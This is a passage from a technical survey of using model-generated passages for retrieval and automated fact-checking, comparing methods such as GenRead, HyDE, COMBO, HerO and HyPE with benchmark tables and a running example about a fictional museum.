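| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 30.2 | 24.1 |
| Diver | 29.4 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| Mean of 14 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 18.9 |

The gains shrink as the retrievers get stronger, as in 2023, but GPT-4's text improved even the strongest one, probably because 29.4 is still a low score. The benefit seems to depend on how much of the evidence a retriever misses on the task at hand, not on how well it does in general. Gains of about three points are less certain than larger ones because papers can report different baselines for the same retriever. For another retriever, RaDeR, Abdallah and colleagues measured 23.5 without added reasoning and 26.8 with GPT-4's, while *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists 25.5 without any.

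Bad text can also affect retrievers of similar strength very differently. When Abdallah and colleagues inserted one or two unrelated words into the queries, ReasonIR's score fell from 24.1 to 19.8, while GTE-Qwen2's rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.3. A false detail in a passage could therefore hurt results with one retriever and be harmless with another, and developers can find out which only by testing their own system.

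The effect also depended on the subject. Averaged over the retrievers, reasoning by the best writers added about 15 points in biology, 14 in earth science and 11 in psychology. On competition mathematics and LeetCode programming problems, reasoning by any of the five writers lowered the score by 2 to 4 points. Abdallah and colleagues explain that these queries are already precise specifications, so the extra words only dilute them.

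Memory may still account for part of the gains. StackExchange is public, so a model may have read the answer that links to the gold page. Su and colleagues argue that leakage is not a serious problem because further training on the benchmark's documents brought no substantial gain. But those documents are the linked pages, and the answers that link to them could leak separately. The LeetCode result counts somewhat against the memory explanation, since solutions to these problems are widely available online and the models' text still did not help. Query2doc's gain on the fictional company's documents is clearer evidence against it, though the gain was only 2.7 points.

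Some claims resemble the question about the bench, such as "Most people in hospital with the disease were vaccinated, so the vaccine doesn't work." The page that rebuts this inference explains the base-rate fallacy, which the claim doesn't mention. When nearly everyone is vaccinated, most patients can be too, even if the vaccine works well. A model can name the fallacy even if the epidemic began after its training cutoff, but it can't supply the new hospital figures, which the checker also needs.

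The claim that the Harsk museum was founded in 1962 is closer to the LeetCode problems. It already contains the name, the event and the year, so the search needs no intermediate concept to reach the museum's page. The same is true of the claim that the museum closed after a fire in November 2026. But if someone claims that the museum broke the law by reopening within two weeks, the evidence includes fire-safety rules that the claim doesn't name. A passage written by the model could help the search find those rules, even though the model has no information about the fire.

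### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Effect of adding a generated passage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever misses much of the evidence | Often a large gain | DPR gained 18.8 points on web searches (Weller and colleagues), and BM25 gained 12.5 on BRIGHT (Abdallah and colleagues) |
| The retriever already finds most of it | Usually a loss, or a gain of about a point if the passage has a small weight | BGE-large lost in 16 of 20 comparisons with the usual methods and gained in all 20 at a weight of 15% (Sun) |
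| The retriever places the subject badly | Probably little, unless the passage has correct details | Contriever found a random subject about 11% of the time (Taghavi and colleagues), who did not test passages |
| Several subjects share the name | Lower recall, especially for the less famous ones | Contriever's Recall@100 fell by 25.5 points with high ambiguity and 17.0 with low (Abe and colleagues) |
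| One document settles the claim, and the store's text differs in style from the passage | A worse ranking | Recall@10 fell from 80.3 to 74.4 (*AstroGenesis*) |
| The claim needs several documents | A slightly better pool, no better ranking | Pool recall rose from 92.0 to 94.3 (*AstroGenesis*) |
| The claim depends on a concept it doesn't name | A gain, even with fairly strong retrievers | The mean of 14 retrievers rose from 18.6 to 24.7 (Abdallah and colleagues) |
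| The query is already a precise specification | A small loss | Scores fell by 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics and LeetCode (Abdallah and colleagues) |

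## Using generated passages to reach a verdict

A judging model that reads a generated passage also reads its invented details. Developers have still given models such passages because models often answer better after writing one.

### Generate, then read

*Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known version of the idea, a method called GenRead. It calls the same model twice and never searches. The first prompt is "Generate a background document to answer the given question", and the second gives the model its own document and asks for the answer. RECITE, whose gains nearly disappeared on obscure subjects, works similarly.

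In theory, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every document $d$ that the model might write:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{d} p(a\mid d,q)\,p(d\mid q)$$

No system can compute that sum, so GenRead writes one highly probable document and answers from it. If that document gives the wrong year for the museum in Harsk, the answer will probably be wrong too, even if most of the other documents the model could have written give 1958.

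The main tests used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions and two sets of claims. Fool Me Twice consists of claims that players of a game wrote to deceive one another.

| What the model read before answering | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | FEVER | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9 | 57.5 | 77.6 | 59.4 |
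| A passage it had written | 28.0 | 59.0 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| A Wikipedia passage found by BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 78.7 | 65.2 |
| Google search results | 28.8 | 58.8 | 82.9 | 66.0 |

Having the model write a passage before judging a claim raised accuracy by 2.8 and 6.1 points, although the model received no new information. This worked about as well as having it read a search result, but the tests favoured generated passages. The claims concern subjects that Wikipedia covers, and the model had to choose between two labels, so it never had to recognise that the evidence was insufficient.

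In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model to read ten passages at a time. On FEVER, it reached 89.6% accuracy with generated passages, 90.2% with retrieved ones and 91.8% with a combination of the two. The researchers suggest that retrieval does well here because a claim, unlike a short question, already contains most of what a search needs.

Generated passages did worse on Natural Questions, at 45.6% against 50.1% for Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to questions whose answers change over time, which make up about one in six of the set. A developer can add last week's news to a document store, but GenRead's model would have to be retrained to include it. Yu and colleagues also warn that generated passages may favour names that are more common in the training data, which would be a handicap on questions about a town like Harsk.

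### Real and generated passages side by side

One question in Natural Questions asks who plays Charlotte in the fourth season of the television series *The Strain*. The retrieved Wikipedia passage correctly names Rhona Mitra. The generated passage names Alexandra Breckenridge, and a model that read both passages answered Breckenridge.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, tried to prevent such errors with a system called COMBO. It trains one classifier to estimate whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for the right answer, and another to estimate whether a generated passage agrees with that passage. COMBO then pairs generated passages with retrieved ones to maximize total agreement, and gives the reading model the best pairs first. A pair scores zero if the retrieved passage looks irrelevant, however convincing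 the generated one is. COMBO beat competing methods on three of four question sets, by up to 1.9 points. It would give the museum little protection, because it passes every pair to the reading model, including those that score zero.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured how strongly models prefer generated text. They collected questions that a model answered correctly from a generated passage and wrongly from a retrieved one, or the reverse, then gave the model both passages in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

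| Model | Only the generated passage was right | Only the retrieved passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 21.5 |

GPT-4's preference for the generated passage was reasonable on these questions. The generated passage was right in 1,120 of GPT-4's 1,883 conflicts, so always trusting it would have scored 59%, while always trusting the retrieved passage would have scored 41%. GPT-4 scored 61%. For claims about Harsk, the retrieved page is more likely to be right, so a model with the same preference would usually be wrong.

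GPT-3.5 preferred generated passages even when they contradicted its own memory. On questions where its unaided answer differed from both passages, it gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's 13% and its own less than 1%. Two properties of the text mattered more than agreement with memory. Generated passages shared more words with the question, with an average overlap of 0.37 against 0.18 on TriviaQA. They were also complete, whereas the retrieved passages were pieces of about 100 words cut from longer articles. When the researchers cut the generated passages short too, the preference of the larger Llama 2 model fell from 0.61 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means always choosing the generated passage.

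A generated passage about a claim will repeat the claim's wording, so it should have the same advantage over a museum's web page. Better retrieval helps only a little. Even when the researchers used passages that people had marked as containing the answer, the smaller Llama 2 model followed the generated passage in about 73% of the conflicts.

Those models are all from 2023, and newer studies bear on the question less directly. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples with contradictions inside the supplied text, including misinformation and outdated facts. They report that current models still fall short at resolving them. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes findings that seem to disagree, with some studies reporting that models stick to memory and others that they follow the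 text. One study found that models followed a single coherent passage that contradicted their memory, but stuck to memory when they had passages supporting each side. A generated passage usually agrees with memory, so adding one beside a real page that contradicts memory gives the model passages on both sides.

The number of passages can also affect the verdict. *Task Matters* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to favor the answer that more documents repeat. If eight generated passages give 1962 and only the museum's own page gives 1958, a judging model may choose 1962.

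### The circularity argument

Agreement between a generated passage and the judging model looks like confirmation. The argument against counting it as such goes as follows:

1. A passage written without a search contains only what the weights and the prompt supply.
2. The judging model uses the same weights and sees the same claim.
3. A false fact in the weights, or a false year in the claim, will therefore tend to affect the passage and the verdict together.
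4. Agreement between two sources raises confidence only if one of them would probably have disagreed when the other was wrong.

Agreement between the passage and the judge therefore adds little evidence. Using a different model as the judge probably helps only a little, because two models trained on the web will have many of the same pages in their training data, including any that copied a misprinted founding date. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences tests, models also favored passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

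Some invented numbers show how much is at stake. Suppose that half of all claims about the founding dates of small museums are true, and that the model can recall the right date 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, it copies the year from the claim 60% of the time and otherwise writes a different year. The chances that the passage contains the claimed year are:

$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{true}) = 0.3 + 0.7\times0.6 = 0.72 \qquad P(\text{match}\mid\text{false}) = 0.7\times0.6 = 0.42$$

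When the passage contains the claimed year, the chance that the claim is true is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.42), or 63%. The same model then reads the passage and answers "supported". If it would do so whenever the years match, its verdict adds no information, and the chance stays at 63%. A developer who treated the verdict as independent evidence of the same strength would calculate 0.72² / (0.72² + 0.42²), or 75%.

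The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Situation | Match if the claim is true | Match if the claim is false | Chance that a matched claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the claim | 72% | 42% | 63% |
| The same, but writing raises recall from 30% to 40% | 76% | 36% | 68% |
| The prompt asks an open question without the year, and a guess hits the claimed year 2% of the time | 31.4% | 1.4% | 96% |
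| The same, but for 5% of false claims the model has learned the same error as the claimant | 31.4% | 6.4% | 83% |
| The event is newer than the training data, and the prompt contains the claim | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The second row covers the usual reply to the circularity argument, that writing helps a model recall facts. GenRead's gains support this reply, since the same model wrote and read the passages, and related facts in a passage can lead a model to the one it needs. But even if writing improves the passage, the passage is still only one source, so the judge's agreement with it should not raise confidence further.

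Leaving the year out of the prompt makes a match far more informative, but matches become rare. In the third row, only about 16% of claims produce one. A mismatch is weak evidence against a claim, because the model may not know the date, and the claim still has a 41% chance of being true. The system would have to search for evidence on the remaining 84% of claims. The developer also doesn't know the real rates and would have to measure them on niche claims with known answers.

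### Real evidence that models don't use

A judging model can fall back on outdated memory even when current evidence is available. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any of the models' developers. The facts, each with an outdated and a current value, include athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and drug labels.

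The team first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, with its own web search. For each fact, they then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same list of ten search results, each with a title, address and snippet. The list always included the page with the right answer, and the models could open pages from it.

Without a search, the models judged 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, excluding cases where they declined to answer. With the fixed results, this rose to 77% to 94%. The remaining errors often occurred because the models didn't read the pages. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 76% of searches ended without the model opening a page.

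| What the model did | Answers checked | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 990 | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 632 | 1.3% |

Overall, 3.7% of answers were outdated. But for sports facts, 20.2% of the open models' answers were outdated when the models had not opened any page. Search snippets for sports facts often mixed old and new information, and for 70% of these facts, at least one snippet gave the player's former club.

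In one case, the team asked Luna on 8 August 2026 to check a claim that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's site. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

These rates alone don't show that reading pages fixes the problem, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of fact than for others. A separate experiment on 50 football and basketball transfers gives better evidence. The models had to check claims that named a player's former club.

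| Model | Accepted the false claim with no evidence | With the list of search results | With the Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma failed 14 times with the search results, and it opened no page in any of those cases. The two smaller models accepted more false claims with the search results than with no evidence. For a developer, the simplest remedy is to give the judging model the full text of the retrieved page instead of letting it choose what to open.

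That left Qwen3 with eight errors. To find the cause, Walters and colleagues examined the internal workings of three open models. Their prompt began with a short list of facts about a player, including the former club, and one version added the player's current Wikipedia page. They estimated which club the model favoured at each layer. In the failed cases, Qwen3 ranked the new club above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old club's enough.

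Walters and colleagues did not test generated passages, but a list of facts with one outdated line closely resembles a generated passage. A generated passage describing the Harsk museum's galleries and opening hours could compete with a news report about the fire in the same way. The analysis by Walters and colleagues covers only sports transfers and does not prove what causes the failures.

A model can interpret the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The judging model received a sentence that contradicts the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The system's checking rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

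### HerO and the AVeriTeC competitions

Two competitions built on AVeriTeC provide the best test of generated passages on real claims. HerO, a system that Yoon, Jung and colleagues describe in *HerO at AVeriTeC* (2024), placed second in the 2024 competition. They later ran the leakage test on FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC.

HerO uses the generated passages only for searching. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, writes eight short fact-checking articles about the claim. BM25 searches with the claim and the articles together and keeps 10,000 sentences. A dense retriever then ranks these sentences with an averaged vector, as in HyDE, and keeps the ten best. Another model turns each sentence into a question and answer, and a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on AVeriTeC uses the questions and answers to give the verdict.

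The team used 500 development claims to test the search step with and without the generated articles. They scored how closely the wording of the retrieved sentences matched that of the annotators' answers.

| Search method | Score |
|---|---|
| Claim alone, BM25 | 0.187 |
| Claim alone, BM25 and dense ranking | 0.260 |
| With articles by GPT-4o-mini | 0.277 |
| With articles by Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.280 |

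The dense ranking added 0.073 and the articles added 0.020. The published tests don't show whether the articles improved the verdicts, because they all use the same search method. Further training of the judging model had a much larger measured effect. It raised the AVeriTeC score, the share of claims with a correct verdict and adequate evidence, from 0.42 to 0.58. All the development claims date from 2020 or earlier, so Llama 3.1 may have been trained on articles that settle them.

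The scoring method also weakens the result. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, by Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), reports that the word-matching score from 2024 had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence, so a gain of 0.020 on it may not mean better evidence. On the test claims, HerO scored 0.57, against 0.63 for the winner and 0.11 for the organisers' baseline.

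For 2025, the organisers replaced the word-matching score with a language model that checks how many facts in the reference evidence a system found. They collected 1,000 new claims from 2024 and required systems to use open models that could run on one graphics processor in about a minute per claim. The table shows how each system searched.

| System | What it searched with | Score |
|---|---|---|
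| CTU AIC | The claim itself | 0.332 |
| HerO 2 | The claim and hypothetical fact-checking articles | 0.271 |
| Yellow Flash | Generated questions with invented answers | 0.253 |
| FZIGOT | Generated questions | 0.244 |
| EFC | Generated questions | 0.205 |
| Checkmate | Generated questions with invented answers | 0.204 |
| Organisers' baseline | The claim and hypothetical fact-checking articles | 0.202 |
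| OldJoe | Four queries for each generated question | 0.152 |

The winner used no generated text in its search, and the systems that did are spread across the ranking. The ranking doesn't show how much the passages helped, because the systems also differ in their models and in how much text those models are given. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, attribute their win mainly to the amount of source text given to their judging model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, which is up to 60,000 characters for each claim. This fits the finding that models do better with whole pages than with fragments. They add that Qwen3 is recent enough to have been trained on slightly more of the test claims than older models.

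*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes HerO 2, the successor to HerO, and reports that retrieving whole documents instead of single sentences raised the system's evidence score from 0.374 to 0.522. None of the published comparisons removes the generated articles, and the baseline also uses such articles, so the gap between the two systems doesn't show whether the articles help.

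The winning method would also have a harder task outside the competition, because the document store for each claim came partly from searches with the annotators' own questions and answers. On a sample of 20 claims, the organisers found complete evidence for 6 by searching the web with the claim alone, for 9 with generated questions, and for 16 with the annotators' questions. No annotator has written questions for a claim about Harsk, so finding the right pages on the web is a larger part of the task. The 2026 competition, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), moved on to claims that combine images and text.

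### Passages written for false claims

Most claims that reach fact-checkers are false. In the 2025 test set, 71.9% were refuted, so a method that works only for true claims would fail on most of the data.

HerO prompts a model to write an article passage "to support, refute, indicate not enough evidence, or present conflicting evidence". The model therefore has to choose a position from memory, before any search. If it hasn't learned when the Harsk museum opened, it may write a confident article that agrees with the false date. That error does far more harm when the article is used to judge the claim than when it is used to search for evidence.

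Models often go along with a false statement in the prompt. Walters and colleagues asked models to add a citation supporting an outdated statement. With fixed search results, the models supplied one in 48 of 311 cases instead of refusing. Models are probably more likely to go along with a false statement when writing a whole passage, since they don't need a real page to do it.

Asking for two passages, one for the claim and one against it, does not solve the problem. A model with no information about the museum can write just as fluently that it opened in 1962 as that it opened in 1971, so the judge would be choosing between two invented passages. Both can still be useful as search queries, since each may match different words on the real page.

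The invented year 1971 would lead the judge to the correct verdict, "refuted", for a false reason. A test that scores only verdicts would still mark the answer correct. On the 2025 claims, a system that always answered "refuted" would get 72% of the labels right. A developer testing on niche claims should therefore also require adequate evidence, as AVeriTeC does.

Full systems often make the opposite error and give a firm verdict on thin evidence. In the 2025 competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence". People also gave their own verdicts on 198 samples of the systems' evidence. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had agreed only 24% of the time, answering "refuted" in 41% of cases and "supported" in 30%. The sample is small, but this pattern would be a serious weakness for claims about Harsk, where "not enough evidence" is often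 the right answer.

A generated passage may be outdated and contradict the claim about the fire, although the claim is true. Even if the judge also has the news report, its verdict depends on which text it follows, and the passage may repeat more of the claim's words than the report does.

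## Search methods that rely less on the model's memory

A search needs words that appear on the right page. A model can help find them without stating anything about Harsk from memory, either by rewording the claim or by reading real documents before it writes.

### Rewording, splitting and leaving blanks

The model rewords the claim in two or three ways, keeping every name and date, and the system searches with each version. "The Harsk Maritime Museum opened its doors in 1962" matches the museum's own page better than the original claim does, because the page never uses the word "founded". Rewording requires only knowledge of the language, so the method works the same way for the fire. This adds a short model call and a few more searches.

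The evidence that rewording a query improves search is mixed. On the documents of the fictional company, which no model had read, rewording helped as much as a Query2doc passage. Diei (2026), in *When Does Query Expansion Help Agent Memory?*, found no such gain in the logs of a software agent, a program that edits and tests code by itself. A language model wrote 4,000 questions, each aimed at one of 5,000 stored steps. Dense search put the right step in its top five for 68.5% of the questions, and adding two paraphrases to every question gave about 68.3%. Rewording also can't supply a missing term such as "customs house", and every reworded version repeats the claim's false year.

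A claim that joins several facts can be easier to check in parts. "The Harsk museum, founded in 1962, closed after a fire" becomes one claim about the founding and another about the closure, and each has to repeat the town's name. In the small sample from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, searches using generated questions found complete evidence somewhat more often than searches using the claim alone. But splitting can lose the connection between the parts, since a museum can have a fire and close for some other reason. Some parts also depend on others. A system has to identify the county where the Rodney King riots took place before it can look up that county's population rank.

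To get the form of a document without the invented facts, a developer can ask the model for a passage with names, dates and numbers left blank, such as "The museum opened in [year] in a building that once served as [former use]". Software deletes the blanks and adds the rest to the query. BM25 gains little from this because the remaining words, such as "opened" and "building", are common, but a dense retriever might benefit from the form. The prompt must also forbid specific descriptions, because a model told only to omit names, dates and numbers could still write "a converted lighthouse", the error that misled the search for Harsk. Published tests of such prompts are hard to find.

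### Searching first and expanding with the results

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus-Steered Query Expansion with Large Language Models*, took much of the added text from retrieved documents. Their method has three steps:

1. BM25 searches with the original query and returns ten documents, each cut to 128 tokens.
2. A language model picks the relevant ones and copies out the sentences that make them relevant.
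3. BM25 searches again with several copies of the query, the copied sentences and two passages that the model writes from memory.

In a check of 1,000 copied sentences, 830 matched the source word for word.

The team tested the method with GPT-3.5 on questions and documents that appeared after the release of GPT-4, so the model had to guess. NDCG@10 was 68.4 for BM25 alone, 62.0 with passages written from memory and 82.6 with the full method. For a question about the screen resolution of the Vision Pro headset, the passage from memory described optometry software made by Zeiss, while the copied sentences gave the pixel count of the headset's displays. The test set was very small, as the scores for the top-ranked result are consistent with only 21 questions. On SciFact, where memory is more useful, passages from memory alone scored 70.5 and the full method 69.6.

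For the claim that the Harsk museum was founded in 1962, the first search returns the few documents that name the town. The model copies a sentence about the former customs house from the museum's page, and the second search can then find council minutes that discuss the customs house without naming the museum. But by then the system already has a page that refutes the claim. If the first search had missed every relevant page, the model would have had nothing useful to copy. The method helps most when the first search finds the museum's page but ranks it too low to be read, such as eighth when the judging model reads only five results.

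For the claim about the fire, the first search may return the news report along with several old guidebooks. If the model copies the guidebooks' sentences about galleries and opening hours, the second search will tend to return outdated pages, as it would if the model had written a passage from memory. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model copy only from documents dated in or after the month named in the claim.

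Jedidi and Lin compared retrieved text with text from memory more evenly. In one version, Qwen3-14B rated ten BM25 results and kept those with the highest rating, up to eight. In another, it wrote eight passages from memory. Rocchio's formula then added words from the kept results or the written passages to a BM25 query. The table gives NDCG@20.

| Source of the added words | Mean of 13 datasets | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
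|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 69.2 | 18.7 |
| Retrieved documents | 43.0 | 74.5 | 23.8 |
| Passages from memory | 44.5 | 74.2 | 29.9 |
| Passages written after reading ten results | 44.6 | 75.3 | 27.9 |
| Retrieved documents and passages from memory | 45.2 | 75.8 | 28.6 |

Passages written from memory had a small average lead over retrieved text, partly because the model could always write eight passages but often found fewer than eight good documents. When Jedidi and Lin limited the number of passages to the number of documents found, the lead shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. Retrieved text caught up when the model rated about 20 results, and it reached 46.1 when a stronger dense retriever ran the first search. Rating more documents takes longer, and with many long documents it was much slower than HyDE. Memory's clearest lead was on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence comes from Wikipedia,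 so that lead may not carry over to Harsk.

The extra words can come from retrieved passages instead of a language model. *CeQe* (Kahirov, Deshpande and Sundararaman, 2026) runs a dense search, scores the results with a reranker, and identifies the words in each passage that contributed most to its score. It then adds up to ten of those words to the BM25 query. For a question about the side effects of ibuprofen, one of the words is "nausea". Recall@100 rose from 0.19 to 0.26 on Climate-FEVER but fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on FEVER, whose claims already use Wikipedia's wording. A full search with merging and reranking took about 557 milliseconds.

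This method relies on dense search finding the right topic when keyword search fails. With rare names, keyword search often succeeds where dense search fails. If the dense retriever places Harsk near other coastal towns, the top passages will describe those towns' museums, and "Velby" may end up in the keyword query.

### Keeping the claim in a search of its own

A system that also searches with the original claim has two ranked lists to merge. *Reciprocal rank fusion* is a common way to do this:

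$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the lists $r$ in which document $d$ appears. Because the formula uses only ranks, the developer doesn't need to put BM25 scores and vector similarities on the same scale. Merging the lists takes almost no compute.

Several runs of the system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* merged BM25 and dense searches in this way. Their official scores are in mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked earlier. In the fourth batch of questions, BM25 alone scored 0.1951. Merging it with a dense search on the question lowered the score to 0.1163, and using HyDE in the dense search raised it back to 0.1959. In the third batch, the merged search with HyDE scored 0.1419, against 0.1887 for BM25 alone. The merged search with HyDE therefore did not clearly beat keyword search with the original question in either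 batch. The contest's final relevance judgments could still change these scores.

Merging doesn't fully protect a new fact either. For example, one search might use the claim about the fire while the other uses a generated passage that describes the museum as open.

| Page | Rank with the claim | Rank with the outdated passage | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum's own page | 4 | 1 | 0.0320 |
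| Town guidebook | 5 | 2 | 0.0315 |
| News report of the fire | 1 | 30 | 0.0275 |

The report ranked first in the claim-only search, but any page in the top twelve of both lists now ranks above it. The example store holds eleven other documents that mention Harsk, so the report could easily drop out of the five results that reach the judging model. Reserving two or three of those five places for the best results of the claim-only search would prevent this.

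### Expanding only some claims

A developer can also skip the passage when it is unlikely to help. For the software logs, Diei expanded a question only if the best match in the dense search had a cosine similarity below 0.65. Each expansion consisted of two hypothetical log entries and two paraphrases, and rank fusion merged the results.

| Policy | Recall@5 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never expand | 68.5 | 0 |
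| Always expand | 69.2 | 899 |
| Expand a random 46% of questions | 68.9 | about half of 899 |
| Expand when the similarity is low (48% of questions) | 69.4 | 405 |

Selection halved the cost, but choosing by similarity was barely better than choosing at random, and the difference could be due to chance. Expansion turned a failed search into a successful one for 5.3% of the questions and did the reverse for 4.2%, so even a perfect selection rule would have gained only about five points over never expanding.

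For claims about obscure subjects, similarity may be the wrong signal. A low score means that the search found no close match, which is likely for a little-known museum, so under this rule the model would write a passage where its memory is weakest. Better reasons to skip the model-written passage are a claim date after the model's training cutoff or disagreement among its sampled answers.

### Writing when the documents enter the store

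A model that reads the museum's page doesn't have to remember the museum. Vake, Vičič and Tošić (2026), in *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a method called Hypothetical Prompt Embeddings, or HyPE:

1. Software splits each document into chunks of text.
2. A language model reads each chunk and writes the questions that it answers, giving names in full.
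3. A dense retriever turns every question into a vector, and the index links the vector to the chunk.
4. At search time, the system compares the user's question with the stored questions and returns the linked chunks.

The table gives precision at 1, the percentage of searches whose first result was relevant.

| Dataset | Plain dense search | HyDE | HyPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-dataset-12000 (general knowledge) | 55.8 | 55.1 | 82.6 |
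| Ragas-WikiQA (Wikipedia facts) | 51.7 | 53.0 | 86.6 |
| MultiHopRAG (questions that combine documents) | 36.2 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 73.6 | 69.8 | 68.7 |

Vake and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain on MS MARCO to its short passages, which already share many words with the questions. The benefit is likely larger for long pages where only one sentence matters.

HyPE needs one model call per chunk, which came to 676,193 calls for the MS MARCO collection, and none at search time. It can return the same chunk several times, because several of the chunk's stored questions may match the query. For a claim checker that reads five results, three copies of the museum's page would leave less room for other evidence, so the system should remove duplicates.

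This method works well for the Harsk claims. When the developer adds the museum's page to the store, the model reads that the museum opened in 1958 in the former customs house and writes "When did the Harsk Maritime Museum open?" Because the claim is a statement, the developer turns it into the question "When was the Harsk Maritime Museum founded?" before searching, which also removes the false year. The two questions are nearly the same, so the system returns the page. When the news report arrives in November 2026, a model with an earlier cutoff can still read it and write "Why did the Harsk Maritime Museum close?", so the report becomes easy to find as soon as the developer indexes it.

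HyPE fails if the model doesn't write a question about the relevant detail. For example, council minutes about drains and parking may mention the museum's opening in one line, and none of the stored questions may cover it. The retriever may also confuse Harsk with Velby in a question as easily as in a passage, so keyword search remains useful alongside HyPE.

Adding outside information to a document is riskier. For each name the retriever is likely to handle badly, Taghavi and colleagues take the two best matches from a search of the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Their software either appends these to the document or has a language model insert a short explanation. For a museum without an article, these matches would probably describe other museums, and the error would stay in the index for every later search.

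The system in *RAG without Forgetting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores query expansions only after they have worked. It checks whether the expanded query found the right document or led to a correct final answer, and if so, adds the useful parts of the expansion to the representations of the documents they helped to find. Averaged over 13 datasets, NDCG@1 rose from 26.3 to 38.5 for BM25 and from 48.6 to 55.7 for the dense retriever BGE-large. Later searches took 150 to 280 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 15 seconds for HyDE.

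The gains depend on people asking about the same documents again. On five datasets where no two questions shared a gold document, dense retrievers stayed within about 3% of their original scores. The Harsk museum's page has no stored expansions if nobody has asked about the museum before, and a news report published yesterday has none either. The system also has to know which past answers were right, which a claim checker often can't find out.

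### Training the retriever on rare names

Dense retrievers can learn to handle obscure subjects better. One approach has a language model read passages and write a question about each, then trains the retriever on the pairs. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates questions by filling templates with Wikidata facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages few people read. It keeps a question only if a second model can reconstruct it from its vector, on the theory that such questions are easier to learn from.

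They trained Contriever on 22,000 of these questions and tested it on PopQA. The table gives the percentage of questions about the rarest subjects for which the answer appeared in the top ten passages.

| Search method | Answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 |
| Contriever before training | 52.3 |
| Contriever trained on randomly chosen rare questions | 66.8 |
| Contriever trained on the selected questions | 74.5 |
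| The same, with a classifier that sends some questions to BM25 | 79.1 |

Better search also led to better answers. GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of these questions correctly from memory, 30.5% with BM25 and 41.4% with the trained retriever.

The team reviewed 50 failures, and 72% involved names with unusual spellings, which keyword search handles better. "Harsk" is short and simple, so it may be an easier case. But a museum missing from Wikidata would not appear in the training questions, and it's unclear how well the skill carries over to unseen names. The team removed the facts used in PopQA from the training data, but a subject could still appear in both sets with different facts. Training takes computing time only once, and it adds no language model call to each search. A trained retriever can also find a new document about a new event if the retriever represents the name well.

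### Search agents

A search agent is a language model that runs a search, reads the results and decides what to search for next. For the Rodney King claim, an agent can find the county on one page and then search for its population rank, so it doesn't need to recall either fact. A model that writes a passage to search with has to supply both facts before the search begins.

*Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) describes an agent trained with rewards to write several queries at a time. Going from one query to two improved results by an average of 6.7%, but adding query expansion without the training made the agent perform worse.

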